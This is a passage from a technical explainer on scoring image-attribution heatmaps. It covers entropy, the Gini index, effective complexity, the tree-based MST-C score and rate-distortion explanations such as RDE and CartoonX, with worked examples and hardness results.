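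To compute the index, sort the shares from smallest to largest and write $p_{(k)}$ for the *k*-th smallest. Then

$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{d} p_{(k)} \, \frac{d-k+0.5}{d}$$

A higher score is better this time. The fraction on the right is a weight that falls from nearly 1 for the smallest share to nearly 0 for the largest, so importance concentrated in the top pixels reduces the score little. In the four-pixel example, the weights are 0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125. The weighted sum is 0.1 × (0.875 + 0.625 + 0.375) + 0.7 × 0.125 = 0.275, so *G* = 1 − 2 × 0.275 = 0.45.

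| Shares of four pixels | Entropy in nats (lower is better) | Gini index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.79, 0.07, 0.07, 0.07 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.45 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 0 |

Entropy and the Gini index rank the same heatmaps as most and least concentrated, but entropy ranks the second row above the third and the Gini index reverses that order. Which of two heatmaps is more concentrated can therefore depend on the score used.

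The supplement to the paper gives a score of 1.0 for a heatmap with a single non-zero value, but the formula gives 1 − 1/*d*, where *d* is the number of pixels. That is 0.99998 for a 224 × 224 heatmap, so the difference is harmless at full size. It matters when scoring a coarse Grad-CAM grid before stretching it, since a 2 × 2 grid can never score above 0.75.

Chalasani and colleagues used the index to compare models rather than attribution methods. They compared ordinary image classifiers with ones that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on images with small, deliberately harmful alterations. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, adversarial training raised the average Gini index of integrated gradients heatmaps by 0.081 and lowered accuracy by 0.57%. L1 regularisation, the standard way to make a model's weights sparse, raised the index by only 0.022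 and lowered accuracy more. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, adversarial training raised the index by 0.06 and L1 regularisation raised it by 0.004.

This seems a good use of a map-only score. The attribution method and the images stay the same, so a change in sparseness has to come from the model. The score still doesn't show whether the sparser heatmaps are more faithful.

The team reported increases rather than raw scores because MNIST images are mostly black, and even an ordinary classifier gets a high Gini index on them. With a black baseline, integrated gradients also gives every black pixel exactly 0, regardless of how the model uses it. Differences in raw Gini scores across image collections could therefore reflect the pictures more than the explanations.

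Like file size, both scores are easy to improve without improving the attribution method. Squaring the four values in the running example changes their shares to roughly 0.94, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02. Entropy falls from 0.94 to 0.28, and the Gini index rises from 0.45 to 0.69. The pixel-flipping result would not change, because it depends only on the order of the pixels.

Researchers still use both scores. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) applies the entropy of shares to explanations of text models. *NObSP* (2026), which proposes a new attribution method, reports Gini sparseness for tabular data and images. It warns that no single metric is neutral across families of attribution methods, so it reports several.

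### Effective complexity, with and without the model

The crudest complexity score is the number of features with a non-zero value. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, include this count but point out that it considers each feature on its own. Their alternative is effective complexity, the smallest number of top-ranked features that is enough to pin down the model's prediction:

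$$k^* = \min\left\{ k : \mathbb{E}\left[\, \ell\big(f(x),\, f(x_{M_k}, X_{\text{rest}})\big) \right] < \varepsilon \right\}$$

Here $M_k$ is the set of *k* features with the largest absolute values in the heatmap. The model receives the true values of those features and random values, $X_{\text{rest}}$, for the others. The function $\ell$ measures how far the new prediction is from the original, and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance the user chooses.

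Suppose the expected loss for the four-pixel heatmap is 0.30 with only the top pixel kept, 0.08 with the top two and 0.03 with the top three. The effective complexity is then 2 at a tolerance of 0.1 and 3 at a tolerance of 0.05. The shares are used only to rank the pixels.

As originally defined, effective complexity depends on more than the heatmap. It is close to rate-distortion because it fixes the largest acceptable distortion and reports the rate.

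Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez tried it on a mathematical function of six variables, two of which have no effect on the output:

$$f(x) = \tfrac{2}{3}e^{x_0+x_1} - x_3 \sin(x_2) + x_2$$

At the point they chose, $x_3$ is 0.99, so the last two terms nearly cancel. As $x_2$ goes from 0 to 1, their sum rises only from 0 to about 0.17, while the exponential term is about 1.37. Gradient sensitivity, integrated gradients and a third method that multiplies each gradient by its input all gave non-zero values to the four active variables, so their plain counts were identical. The effective complexity was 3 for gradient sensitivity and the third method but 4 for integrated gradients, which ranked $x_2$ above the more influential $x_0$. Random values scored 6. A count based only on the explanation could not have shown that one of the four active variables hardly mattered at this point.

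Their second test used a news excerpt and a classifier that assigns topics. Gradient sensitivity, gradient-times-input and integrated gradients each gave non-zero values to 25 words, but their effective complexities were 17, 13 and 6 respectively. The researchers then kept each method's chosen words and replaced the rest with random ones. The classifier still predicted the same topic in 75% to 77% of cases for all three methods, so integrated gradients' 6 words preserved the prediction about as well as gradient sensitivity's 17.

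A single text excerpt is limited evidence about images, but integrated gradients came out as the simplest method here, whereas it had by far the largest JPEG files in the 2020 comparison on photographs. Scattered faint values make a heatmap look busy but don't necessarily affect how many top-ranked features the prediction depends on.

The software version of effective complexity is different again. Quantus' *A toolkit to evaluate neural network explanations*, which describes an open-source library of more than 30 metrics, defines it as the number of absolute values in the heatmap that exceed a threshold. This score uses only the map and is close to the plain count that Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez wanted to improve on, especially if the threshold is very low. Quantus warns that the original authors haven't verified its implementations. *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations for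 models that read documents, instead perturbs the input and records the change in output. Two papers can therefore both report "effective complexity" even though only one of the scores required running the model.

### Why entropy and Gini don't depend on position

Entropy is a sum over pixels, so their order doesn't matter. The Gini formula sorts the values first, which discards their positions. Randomly shuffling a heatmap's pixels would therefore leave both scores unchanged, even if it turned a bright patch on a dog's face into speckle across the whole frame. The threshold count in Quantus wouldn't change either, though file size generally would.

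Shuffling the heatmap changes its score under the original version of effective complexity, because the user then keeps different pixels of the photograph. The score reflects how keeping those pixels affects the model, not how easy the heatmap is to read.

### Building a compactness score from a tree

Mesgari, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Compactness as a Complementary Criterion for Explanation Quality*, set out to measure the arrangement directly. Their team includes Samek, a co-author of the original file-size score. They argue that a heatmap is more legible when its important pixels occupy a small area and form a few tight clusters. MST-C combines these two properties as follows:

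1. Take absolute values and keep only the most important pixels. At the recommended threshold of 80%, this means the top fifth, or about 10,035 pixels in a 224 × 224 heatmap.
2. Treat each remaining pixel as a point and link it to its *k* nearest neighbours. The length of a link is the straight-line distance in pixels.
3. Find the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links with the smallest total length that still connects all the points. Call this length *L*. The number of points |*V*| divided by *L* measures cohesion.
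4. Draw the convex hull, the shape that a rubber band would take if stretched around all the points. If its area is *A*, then 1/√*A* measures how tightly the points are packed into one part of the image.
5. Multiply the two measures together, and multiply the result by the image diagonal to avoid very small numbers.

For an image of height *h* and width *w*, this gives

$$\text{MST-C} = \sqrt{h^2+w^2}\;\cdot\;\frac{|V|}{L}\;\cdot\;\frac{1}{\sqrt{A}}$$

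A higher score is better. The nearest-neighbour rule in step 2 saves time, since linking every pair of 10,035 points would take about 50 million links. The team found that the score settles from about *k* = 5 but recommends *k* = 500, which kept all the points connected in every heatmap they tested. At that setting the calculation takes about 2.5 seconds, which is slow compared with checking a file size, but it doesn't require running the model.

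An example is an 8 × 8 heatmap in which 16 pixels have the same positive value, the rest are zero, and the threshold keeps exactly those 16. If they form a solid 4 × 4 block, the tree needs 15 links of length 1. Measured between pixel centres, the hull is a 3 × 3 square with an area of 9. The diagonal is √128 ≈ 11.3, so the score is 11.3 × (16/15) × (1/3) ≈ 4.0. If the pixels are instead spread out so that neighbours are two pixels apart, every link and every side of the hull doubles in length. This halves both fractions, and the score falls to about 1.0.

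| | Solid block | Two pixels apart | Solid block plus one stray pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree length *L* | 15 | 30 | 20.7 |
| √*A* | 3 | 6 | 4.6 |
| MST-C | 4.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Entropy of shares (nats) | 2.77 | 2.77 | 2.83 |
| Gini index | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.73 |

The first two arrangements have the same entropy and the same Gini index, though a viewer would tell them apart immediately. In the third, the block sits in one corner and a seventeenth pixel of the same value lies in the opposite corner. That extra pixel, which a viewer would probably ignore, halves the MST-C score, mainly because the hull has to stretch across the image to include it.

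### The scores on real heatmaps

Mesgari and colleagues computed MST-C for 250 images from PASCAL VOC. They used two ordinary classifiers, ResNet34 and VGG-16, and an encoder called SimCLR that had learned from images without labels. The attribution methods included three sets of LRP rules and SHAP, which divides the output among the pixels with a method from game theory. They did not use Grad-CAM with SimCLR. The average scores were:

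| Method | ResNet34 | VGG-16 | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 265.0 | 197.8 | – |
| LRP, ε-z⁺-flat rules | 144.7 | 140.0 | 135.5 |
| LRP, ε-γ-zᴮ rules | 131.0 | 135.2 | 129.5 |
| LRP, ε rule | 131.3 | 119.1 | 120.1 |
| SHAP | 116.3 | 118.0 | 122.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 116.0 | 118.2 | 119.2 |

These numbers are about 100 times what the printed formula gives for the reported tree lengths and hull sizes, so the 4.0 in the worked example is on a different scale. On the published scale, the best possible score at the 80% threshold is roughly 320, for a solid region, rounded or square, that covers a fifth of the image.

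Grad-CAM scores best by a wide margin, and integrated gradients is at or near the bottom for every model, which fits its large files in the 2020 comparison. The reported hull "areas" only make sense as square roots of areas. On that reading, the hull of Grad-CAM's important pixels on ResNet34 has the area of a square 124 pixels wide, against 220 for integrated gradients, which is nearly the full width of the image. The tree for integrated gradients is only about 24% longer than Grad-CAM's, so most of Grad-CAM's lead comes from the hull, which one stray pixel can change greatly.

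The hull hardly varies among the other methods, with average widths between 203 and 222, because a noisy heatmap will almost always have a few of its top 10,035 pixels near the corners. Differences among these methods therefore depend mostly on the length of the tree.

A higher score doesn't always mean a more legible heatmap. With the ε rule, LRP scores 131 on ResNet34 and about 120 on the other two models. Mesgari and colleagues attribute the difference to ResNet34's shortcut connections, which leave an artefact that breaks the heatmap into isolated clusters and artificially raises the score.

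### Does the tree add information?

MST-C correlates positively with Gini sparseness, with a coefficient as high as 0.85 for one set of LRP rules on SimCLR, and negatively with entropy and effective complexity. These signs are expected, since lower is better for entropy and effective complexity. To show that MST-C adds information beyond the older measures, the paper presents pairs of heatmaps that look different but score similarly on one of those measures. In the most striking pair, both made with LRP on SimCLR, the heatmaps have effective complexities of 50,172 and 50,176 but MST-C scores of 160.6 and 124.9.

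This pair is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Quantus version of effective complexity was at or near its maximum for both heatmaps. A 224 × 224 heatmap has 50,176 pixels, and the metric counted all of them in one heatmap and all but four in the other. It could hardly have distinguished any two heatmaps without zero or near-zero values. The corresponding pairs for entropy and sparseness are a fairer test, and their differences in MST-C are smaller. The 8 × 8 example makes the point more clearly, because its entropy and Gini scores are identical by construction and not because a threshold was too low.

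The team also compared MST-C with a perturbation test of faithfulness and with a localisation measure, which checks how many of the top-ranked pixels fall inside a hand-drawn outline of the object. It found no consistent correlation with either. Mesgari and colleagues expected this and present MST-C only as a measure of legibility. This restriction is necessary because the soft central disc that compresses to a small file would also score well on MST-C. If the disc's brightness fades steadily from the centre, its top fifth is a solid circle, which would score close to the maximum of 320 and exceed every average in the table.

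### A preference for blobs

The bias towards blobs appears in real heatmaps too. In one experiment on VGG-16, the team that designed MST-C varied the number of early layers in which LRP spreads importance evenly instead of following the learned weights. More such layers make the heatmap coarser. The MST-C score peaked at 307.7 with ten layers, but the team thought the heatmaps looked best with about one. Beyond ten layers the score fell as the blobs grew larger without becoming more cohesive, so MST-C does penalise coarseness, but only when it is extreme.

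Mesgari and colleagues reply that blobs may be blurry and hard to understand but are highly legible, because they are large, connected and high in contrast. This is coherent if legibility means only that a reader can see where the highlighted region is, but it is less convincing for a developer who wants to know which edge or marking the model used.

MST-C also discards the differences in value that entropy and the Gini index measure, because every pixel that remains after the threshold in step 1 counts the same. A heatmap with one bright spot inside a faint halo can get the same score as a region of even brightness. Because the threshold always keeps a fifth of the image, a method that highlights only 2% of the pixels gets most of its score from pixels to which it gave little importance. Varying the threshold from 10% to 90% changed Grad-CAM's score considerably, though the ranking of the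 methods stayed fairly stable.

According to the abstract, MST-C expresses in numbers which heatmaps people find legible. The paper cites earlier research in which users seemed to prefer coherent regions, but its own evidence consists of other metrics and the team's judgement of example heatmaps. Mesgari and colleagues did not ask readers to rate or use the heatmaps, and name a user study as future work.

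## Drawing and reading a rate-distortion curve

A rate-distortion score measures how well the model's output is preserved when only part of the image remains, so it takes the model into account, unlike entropy, the Gini index and MST-C.

Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, used this idea to give what they believed was the first formal definition of relevance. On their definition, a set of pixels is relevant to a decision if the model's score stays nearly constant when those pixels keep their true values and all the others take random ones. Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta (2021), in *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe*, illustrate this with Alice, who has a photograph that a classifier labels "monkey", and Bob, who has the classifier but not the photograph. Alice can send Bob only a limited number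 of pixels, and he fills in the rest at random before running the classifier. If she wants him to get "monkey" too, she should send the pixels that mattered most to the classifier's decision.

### Distortion, rate and the smallest sufficient set

Suppose an image *x* has *d* pixels, and *S* is the set of pixels to keep. Let *y* be a copy of the image with the true values in *S* and random values from the reference distribution everywhere else. The distortion of *S* is half the expected squared change in the model's score:

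$$D(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\big(f(x) - f(y)\big)^2\right]$$

The rate is |*S*|, the number of pixels in the set. The rate-distortion function gives the smallest rate that keeps the distortion within a tolerance ε:

$$R(\varepsilon) = \min\{\,|S| : D(S) \le \varepsilon\,\}$$

Only the distortion requires running the model, so the rate alone is a map-only score.

R(ε) depends on the model, the image and the reference distribution. Unlike effective complexity, it doesn't depend on any heatmap's ranking, and no heatmap can beat it.

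### An example with three inputs

The model *f* = x₁ AND (x₂ OR x₃) has three binary inputs, so it is small enough to work through by hand. The input to explain is (1, 1, 1), which gives an output of 1. Every input outside *S* becomes 0 or 1 with equal probability. The squared change is 1 if the output flips and 0 if it doesn't, so D(*S*) is half the probability of a flip.

If *S* is empty, the output is 1 with probability 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. It flips with probability 5/8, which gives a distortion of 0.3125. The other sets work the same way:

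| Inputs kept | Probability of a flip | D(*S*) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5/8 | 0.3125 |
| {1} | 1/4 | 0.125 |
| {2} or {3} | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| {2, 3} | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| {1, 2} or {1, 3} | 0 | 0 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 0 | 0 |

R(ε) is therefore 2 for any tolerance below 0.125, 1 from there up to 0.3125, and 0 for tolerances of 0.3125 or more.

A heatmap ranks the inputs, and keeping them in that order traces a curve:

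| Ranking | 0 kept | 1 kept | 2 kept | 3 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.3125 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0.3125 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The ranking 1, 2, 3 is better because its distortion falls sooner. With the ranking 2, 3, 1, adding x₃ after x₂ doesn't reduce the distortion, which stays at 0.25 until x₁ is added.

Two sets of two inputs, {1, 2} and {1, 3}, preserve the output perfectly, so the best explanation is not unique. The rankings 1, 2, 3 and 1, 3, 2 trace identical curves, yet the first implies that x₂ matters more than x₃ and the second implies the reverse. The photograph of two dogs is a similar case. A model may therefore still use a pixel that is missing from a smallest sufficient set.

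### From a heatmap to a curve

With a real photograph there are too many possible fillings to average over exactly, so one has to sample:

1. Sort the pixels from most to least important according to the heatmap, and break ties at random.
2. Pick a rate, such as 5% of the pixels, and keep that many from the top of the list.
3. Fill in the others with random values from the reference distribution, run the model and record half the squared change in its score.
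4. Repeat step 3 with new random values and take the average.
5. Do the same at other rates, and plot distortion against rate.

With 20 rates and 64 random fillings at each, one heatmap of one image takes 1,280 runs of the model.

The curves for all heatmaps of the same image start and end at the same points and differ only in between. At a rate of zero the whole image is random, and at 100% it is intact and the distortion is zero. A horizontal line at the tolerance shows how many pixels each heatmap needs, and a vertical line shows how much distortion each one leaves at a given rate. Curves can cross, so one heatmap may be better at a rate of 5% and another at 40%.

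The curve can also rise. For example, the function *f* = x₁ OR (NOT x₂) outputs 1 at the input (1, 1). If both inputs are random, the output is 0 in one case out of four, so the distortion is 0.125. If x₂ is kept at its true value of 1, the output equals x₁, which is 0 half the time, so the distortion rises to 0.25. The true value of x₂ is evidence against the output, much as the gap at the upper left of a handwritten 3 counted against the class "9".

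For some models, no single ranking of the inputs is optimal at every rate, so no heatmap can trace the best possible curve. Suppose the output is 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, or if x₃ and at least two of x₄ to x₇ are 1. At the all-ones input, the best single input to keep is x₃, with a distortion of about 0.12 against 0.16 for x₁ or x₂. But the only pair with zero distortion is {1, 2}. A heatmap that ranks x₃ first misses that pair, and one that ranks x₁ or x₂ first has higher distortion at a rate of one.

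### Why the distance from the optimum is out of reach

Comparing a heatmap with the optimum, R(ε), would show how much it could be improved. Suppose the heatmap's top 3,000 pixels are enough to meet the tolerance. If R(ε) is 2,900, the heatmap is nearly optimal, but if R(ε) is 300, it is poor. However, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* that calculating R(ε) is infeasible in general.

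Their proof uses binary inputs and outputs, with uniformly random bits as replacements. They call a set of inputs δ-relevant if keeping it preserves the output with probability at least δ. This is the same as a distortion of at most (1 − δ)/2, so {1} in the three-input example is 0.75-relevant. The problem is to decide whether a δ-relevant set of at most *k* inputs exists. They showed that for 1/2 ≤ δ < 1 this problem is complete for the complexity class NP^PP, which means it is among the hardest problems in the class.

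The name NP^PP combines two sources of difficulty. NP covers problems where a proposed solution is easy to check but may be hard to find. PP covers counting problems, such as deciding whether most random fillings give the same output. An NP^PP problem requires searching through many candidates, and checking even one of them involves counting. A handwritten digit of 28 × 28 pixels has more than 10²² different sets of ten pixels, each with an enormous number of possible fillings.

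In practice, sampling replaces the exact count with an estimate. Suppose the goal is only to distinguish sets that preserve the output at least 90% of the time from sets that preserve it less than 80% of the time. By the bound that Wäldchen and colleagues use, 220 random fillings give the right answer at least two times in three, regardless of the number of pixels, and more fillings reduce the chance of error.

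The search remains hard even if an approximate answer would do. Keeping all *d* pixels always works, and gives a set at most *d* times as large as the smallest one that works. Wäldchen and colleagues showed that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$ of the smallest, for any α between 0 and 1. With 50,176 pixels and α = 0.1, that factor is about 17,000. The theorem is about how guarantees scale with *d*, so it doesn't rule out success on images of one particular size.

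The proof links the size of the smallest relevant set to satisfiability, the standard hard problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. It uses a function that can output 1 in two ways. One way is through the formula, and a small set of inputs makes this very likely, but only if the formula is satisfiable. The other requires a huge block of extra inputs to all be 1. The smallest relevant set is therefore small if the formula is satisfiable and huge if it isn't, so even a crude estimate of its size would solve the satisfiability problem.

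Neural networks can imitate such logical functions, so the same difficulty applies to them. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves similar limits on approximation for networks with ReLU activations, the common kind that set negative values to zero. The limits also apply when a fixed baseline replaces the missing inputs. One run of the model is then enough to check a set, so all the difficulty is in the search.

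The problem is only a little easier for simpler models. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) shows that the decision problem drops from NP^PP to NP for decision trees. But *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) cites a proof that, even for a tree, it is NP-hard to find a relevant set that contains no smaller relevant set. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) survey these results in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*. The main positive result they know of is a polynomial-time approximation to a relaxed problem for linear models.

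Koriche and colleagues also prove that the problem stays NP^PP-hard if the explanation is a weighted sum of a few inputs instead of a set. They can still bound the error by fitting a sparse linear model to the network's outputs on random inputs near the original. They show that the explanation's relevance error, which corresponds to distortion, is at most $(1+e^{-\sigma})^k$ times the error of the fit, where *k* is the number of inputs the explanation may use and σ controls how closely the random inputs cluster around the original. With *k* = 10 and σ = 3, each input flips with a probability of about 5% and the factor is 1.6. With uniformly random bits, σ is 0 and the factor is 1,024, which makes the bound almost useless. The bound also limits only the error of the explanation found, so a much smaller explanation might have as little error.

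We can feasibly compute a heatmap's own curve but not its distance from the optimum. If the top 3,000 pixels are enough, then R(ε) is at most 3,000, but there is no comparable way to show that it isn't 300. Rate-distortion curves can therefore rank heatmaps against one another, but the best of eight methods might still be far from optimal.

Wäldchen and colleagues stress that their analysis covers the worst case and that people regularly solve NP-hard problems in practice. Networks trained on photographs may well be easier to handle than the functions in the proof. Even so, if a method came close to the optimum on a given photograph, there would usually be no way to confirm it.

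### Replacing the set with a mask

Instead of searching through sets, Macdonald and colleagues gave each pixel a number $s_i$ between 0 and 1. A value of 1 keeps the pixel, 0 replaces it, and anything in between blends its true value with a random one:

$$y = s \odot x + (1-s) \odot n$$

Here *n* is a random image from the reference distribution, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The method, which they called Rate-Distortion Explanation (RDE), looks for the mask that minimises

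$$D(s) + \lambda \lVert s \rVert_1$$

The term ‖s‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values and replaces the number of pixels. The parameter λ is the penalty for keeping one pixel. In the three-input example, with each input either kept or not, {1, 2} and {1, 3} have the lowest total at λ = 0.1, which is 0 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. At λ = 0.15, {1} alone has the lowest total, and at λ = 0.2, keeping nothing does. So λ controls the size of the explanation only indirectly.

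Because the mask can change gradually, gradient descent can improve it step by step. Each step needs the expected distortion, and the team considered sampling potentially infeasible for large images. They used the identity

$$D(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(y)]\big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}[f(y)]$$

so that only the mean and variance of the output are needed. Keeping {2} in the three-input example gives an output with mean 1/2 and variance 1/4. Both terms are then 0.125, and they add up to the 0.25 in the table.

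The team estimated the mean and variance by passing them through the network one layer at a time, a technique known as assumed density filtering. It treats the inputs to each layer as normally distributed. The layer's weights transform the mean and variance by exact formulas, but the output of a ReLU is no longer normally distributed. The method therefore calculates the output's mean and variance and replaces its true distribution with a normal one that has the same mean and variance. For example, if a neuron's input has mean 0 and variance 1, its output after the ReLU has a mean of about 0.40 and a variance of about 0.34.

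Tracking the correlations between all neurons would take too much computation in most networks. A "diagonal" version of RDE ignores these correlations, and a "low-rank" version approximates them. On a photograph of a dog, the low-rank version picked up finer detail in the face.

A mask can also achieve a low rate without selecting anything. If every value is 0.1, the sum is the same as for a mask that fully keeps 10% of the pixels, but no pixel stands out. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) criticizes penalties on the sum because a method can reduce them by dimming the mask, and instead uses a penalty that pushes the mask's values towards a chosen distribution. Tests that rank the pixels and then either fully keep or fully replace each one avoid the problem at the scoring stage, although dimming may still have influenced the ranking.

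### The 2019 relevance-ordering test

To compare RDE with other methods, Macdonald and colleagues adapted pixel-flipping into what they called a relevance-ordering test. It starts from a random image and restores the true pixels, most important first, while recording the distortion. This approximates the rate-distortion curve.

The test used 50 handwritten digits from MNIST and 50 colour photographs from STL-10, with five images from each class. Each point on the curve was an average over 512 random fillings for the digits and 64 for the photographs. The reference distribution was a normal distribution fitted to the training images. The test covered eight families of methods: RDE (in two versions), LRP, gradient sensitivity, SHAP and four others.

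On MNIST, distortion fell fastest for RDE. For a handwritten 6, RDE highlighted an area at the top that distinguishes a 6 from a 0 or an 8. On STL-10, RDE's curve fell fastest at low rates, but other methods had lower distortion at some higher rates. The team explained that RDE produces sparse heatmaps and isn't meant for high rates. Ties probably contribute too. If a sparse mask gives most pixels a value of zero, the test orders those pixels at random, so the later part of the curve depends little on the explanation.

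The study is small by current standards, with one network for each collection. The researchers also chose λ and other settings by trying values on a single image from each collection.

### Grading a method by what it optimises

RDE minimises distortion at a low rate, which is also what scores well on the test. Macdonald and colleagues acknowledge this in their 2021 paper, describing RDE as optimising the test's curve at a single rate. LRP and SHAP were at a disadvantage because neither searches for a small set of input features that preserves the output.

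The result is still informative. RDE only approximates the distortion, and gradient descent can get stuck, so success wasn't guaranteed. Anyone can also check a set that RDE finds by running the model with new random fillings. Whether 5% of the pixels preserve the score doesn't depend on how they were found. The test therefore supports the claim that RDE finds smaller sufficient sets than the other methods at low rates, under this reference distribution. It is much weaker evidence that RDE's heatmaps are more faithful in general.

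Researchers now optimise for such tests. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains an attribution method on deletion and insertion scores, using a smooth approximation to sorting so that gradients can pass through. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) also optimises the insertion curve, but then examines the network's hidden computation, because a partly filled image might produce the right output by a different internal route from the original image. An output-based curve couldn't detect that, because it records only the final score.

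One partial remedy is to score heatmaps with a reference distribution that no method used during its optimisation, since results can depend on the replacement values. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) examines this problem. Another partial remedy is to also score the heatmaps with ordinary pixel-flipping, which gives no automatic advantage to a method optimised to find sufficient sets.

### Fixing the rate in advance

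With the original RDE, a user who wants an explanation of exactly 100 pixels has to keep adjusting λ. Macdonald and colleagues removed this step in 2021 by minimising the distortion under a fixed limit, ‖s‖₁ ≤ *k*. They used the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a 1956 method for constrained optimisation. At each step, it uses the gradient to find up to *k* pixels whose inclusion looks most likely to reduce the distortion, then moves the current mask part of the way towards a mask that keeps exactly those pixels. The new mask is a blend of masks that obey the limit, so it obeys the limit too.

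On MNIST, a mask optimised for one rate had low distortion at that rate but did worse at others. The team tried two ways of doing well at every rate. They first optimised masks for a range of rates and averaged them, so that pixels chosen at many rates rank highest. They also searched directly for the ordering with the lowest average distortion over all rates. In the three-input example, the ranking 1, 2, 3 has an average distortion of (0.125 + 0)/2 = 0.0625, and the ranking 2, 3, 1 has an average of 0.25.

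The direct search gave the best results on MNIST, but it needs a table with a row and a column for every input value. The table is 784 × 784 for a digit but 150,528 × 150,528, or nearly 23 billion entries, for a colour photograph, so the STL-10 comparison leaves the method out. The averaged masks beat the original RDE at all rates on STL-10. This is more evidence of better optimisation, but the test again measures the quantity that the method optimises.

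Work in medical imaging has continued to fix sparsity in advance. *SSplain* (2025) explains a classifier for retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of premature babies. It constrains the mask's sparsity, encourages smoothness with a separate penalty, and allows non-zero values only on blood vessels.

### Counting something other than pixels

A pixel is a natural unit for a photograph, but a sound recording has no pixels. Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions*, generalised RDE so that the mask can apply to any set of components from which one can rebuild the input. They tried several:

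| Input | Unit of rate | Source of replacement values |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | Pixel | Random noise |
| Photograph | Wavelet coefficient | Random noise, adjusted to each scale |
| Musical note | Frequency | A network trained to fill gaps |
| All notes of one instrument | The entire magnitude or phase spectrum | The same network |
| Map of radio signal strength | Building or measurement | A simpler model, for the measurements |

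For the musical notes, magnitude is how strong each frequency is, and phase is how its wave is shifted in time. With only these two units to keep or drop, the mask gave phase a value of nearly 1 for eight of the ten instruments, including guitar and flute. Strings were the reverse, with 1 for magnitude and 0 for phase. Mallet instruments got low values for both. The researchers attributed this to λ, because replacing the whole signal caused less distortion than the penalty for keeping either part. A mask of zeros can therefore mean that the penalty was too high for that input, not that the model uses none of it.

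Taking replacement values from a gap-filling network keeps the altered input realistic, so the model isn't tested on data unlike anything it has seen. But if the network always paints a car next to a traffic light, the car's own pixels will look unnecessary, as Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues point out in *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021). They chose plain noise instead, though it makes the images less realistic.

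That paper introduces CartoonX, which applies RDE to wavelet coefficients. A wavelet transform rewrites an image as a sum of small patterns at different positions and scales, and each coefficient gives the strength of one pattern. A large smooth area such as the sky needs only a few coarse patterns, while sharp edges and texture need many fine ones. Because RDE favors keeping few coefficients, any detail that remains in the final picture should be important to the classifier. For example, when CartoonX explained the label "sports car" for one photograph, it kept the car sharp and blurred the dogs and another vehicle.

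The choice of unit, pixels or wavelet coefficients, can change which parts of an image appear relevant. In one photograph of a snail, the pixel version of RDE marked the inner shell and part of the head as relevant, whereas CartoonX indicated that the shell was enough without the head. Both explained the same classifier, so the classifier can't account for the difference. It may come partly from the penalty weight λ, which was 0.6 for pixels and 3 for wavelets.

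*Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers* also compares rate-distortion curves on 100 random photographs from ImageNet. CartoonX's distortion fell fastest at low rates. In a reversed test, which randomised the most relevant components first, its distortion rose fastest at first. Both tests used the same kind of noise as CartoonX's optimisation, so they are not fully independent of the method.

The larger difficulty is that 5% of the wavelet coefficients and 5% of the pixels are different quantities. Natural images are sparse in wavelets, so Kolek and colleagues expected CartoonX to have an advantage. They report, however, that a *random* choice of wavelet coefficients is no more efficient than a random choice of pixels. That rules out an advantage for every choice of coefficients, but a fairer control would be to keep the largest ones, as ordinary image compression does, without using the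 classifier. If that also beat the pixel-based methods, much of CartoonX's lead would come from counting wavelet coefficients instead of pixels.

CartoonX is also hard to compare with heatmaps because its output is an image, which the paper describes as sufficient to retain the classification. A relevant region that was black in the original stays black in the explanation, so brightness doesn't indicate importance. Blurring can also lead people to over-interpret the explanation. When the classifier labelled a photograph of a man holding a dog "diaper", the researchers saw a baby in the explanation and suggested that the network associates diapers with babies. That is plausible, but people easily see familiar shapes in blurred pictures.

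CartoonX needs access to the model's gradients and takes about 45 seconds per image on a graphics card from that period, compared with half a second for integrated gradients. Later papers have still used wavelets for explanations. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) computes attributions on wavelet coefficients for audio, images and three-dimensional volumes, and *RW-Net* (2025) draws on RDE and CartoonX to classify point clouds, which are three-dimensional shapes stored as sets of points.

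Measuring the rate in bits, as Shannon did, would change the ranking again. Alice has to tell Bob where each pixel belongs as well as its colour. For 5,018 scattered pixels, 10% of a 224 × 224 image, the positions alone take roughly 23,500 bits. If the same number of pixels forms a solid rectangle, four numbers describe its position and size, and they take only 32 bits. A rate in pixels does not distinguish the two cases, and neither does entropy or the Gini index, but a rate in bits favours the rectangle.

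## Combining size and model response in one number

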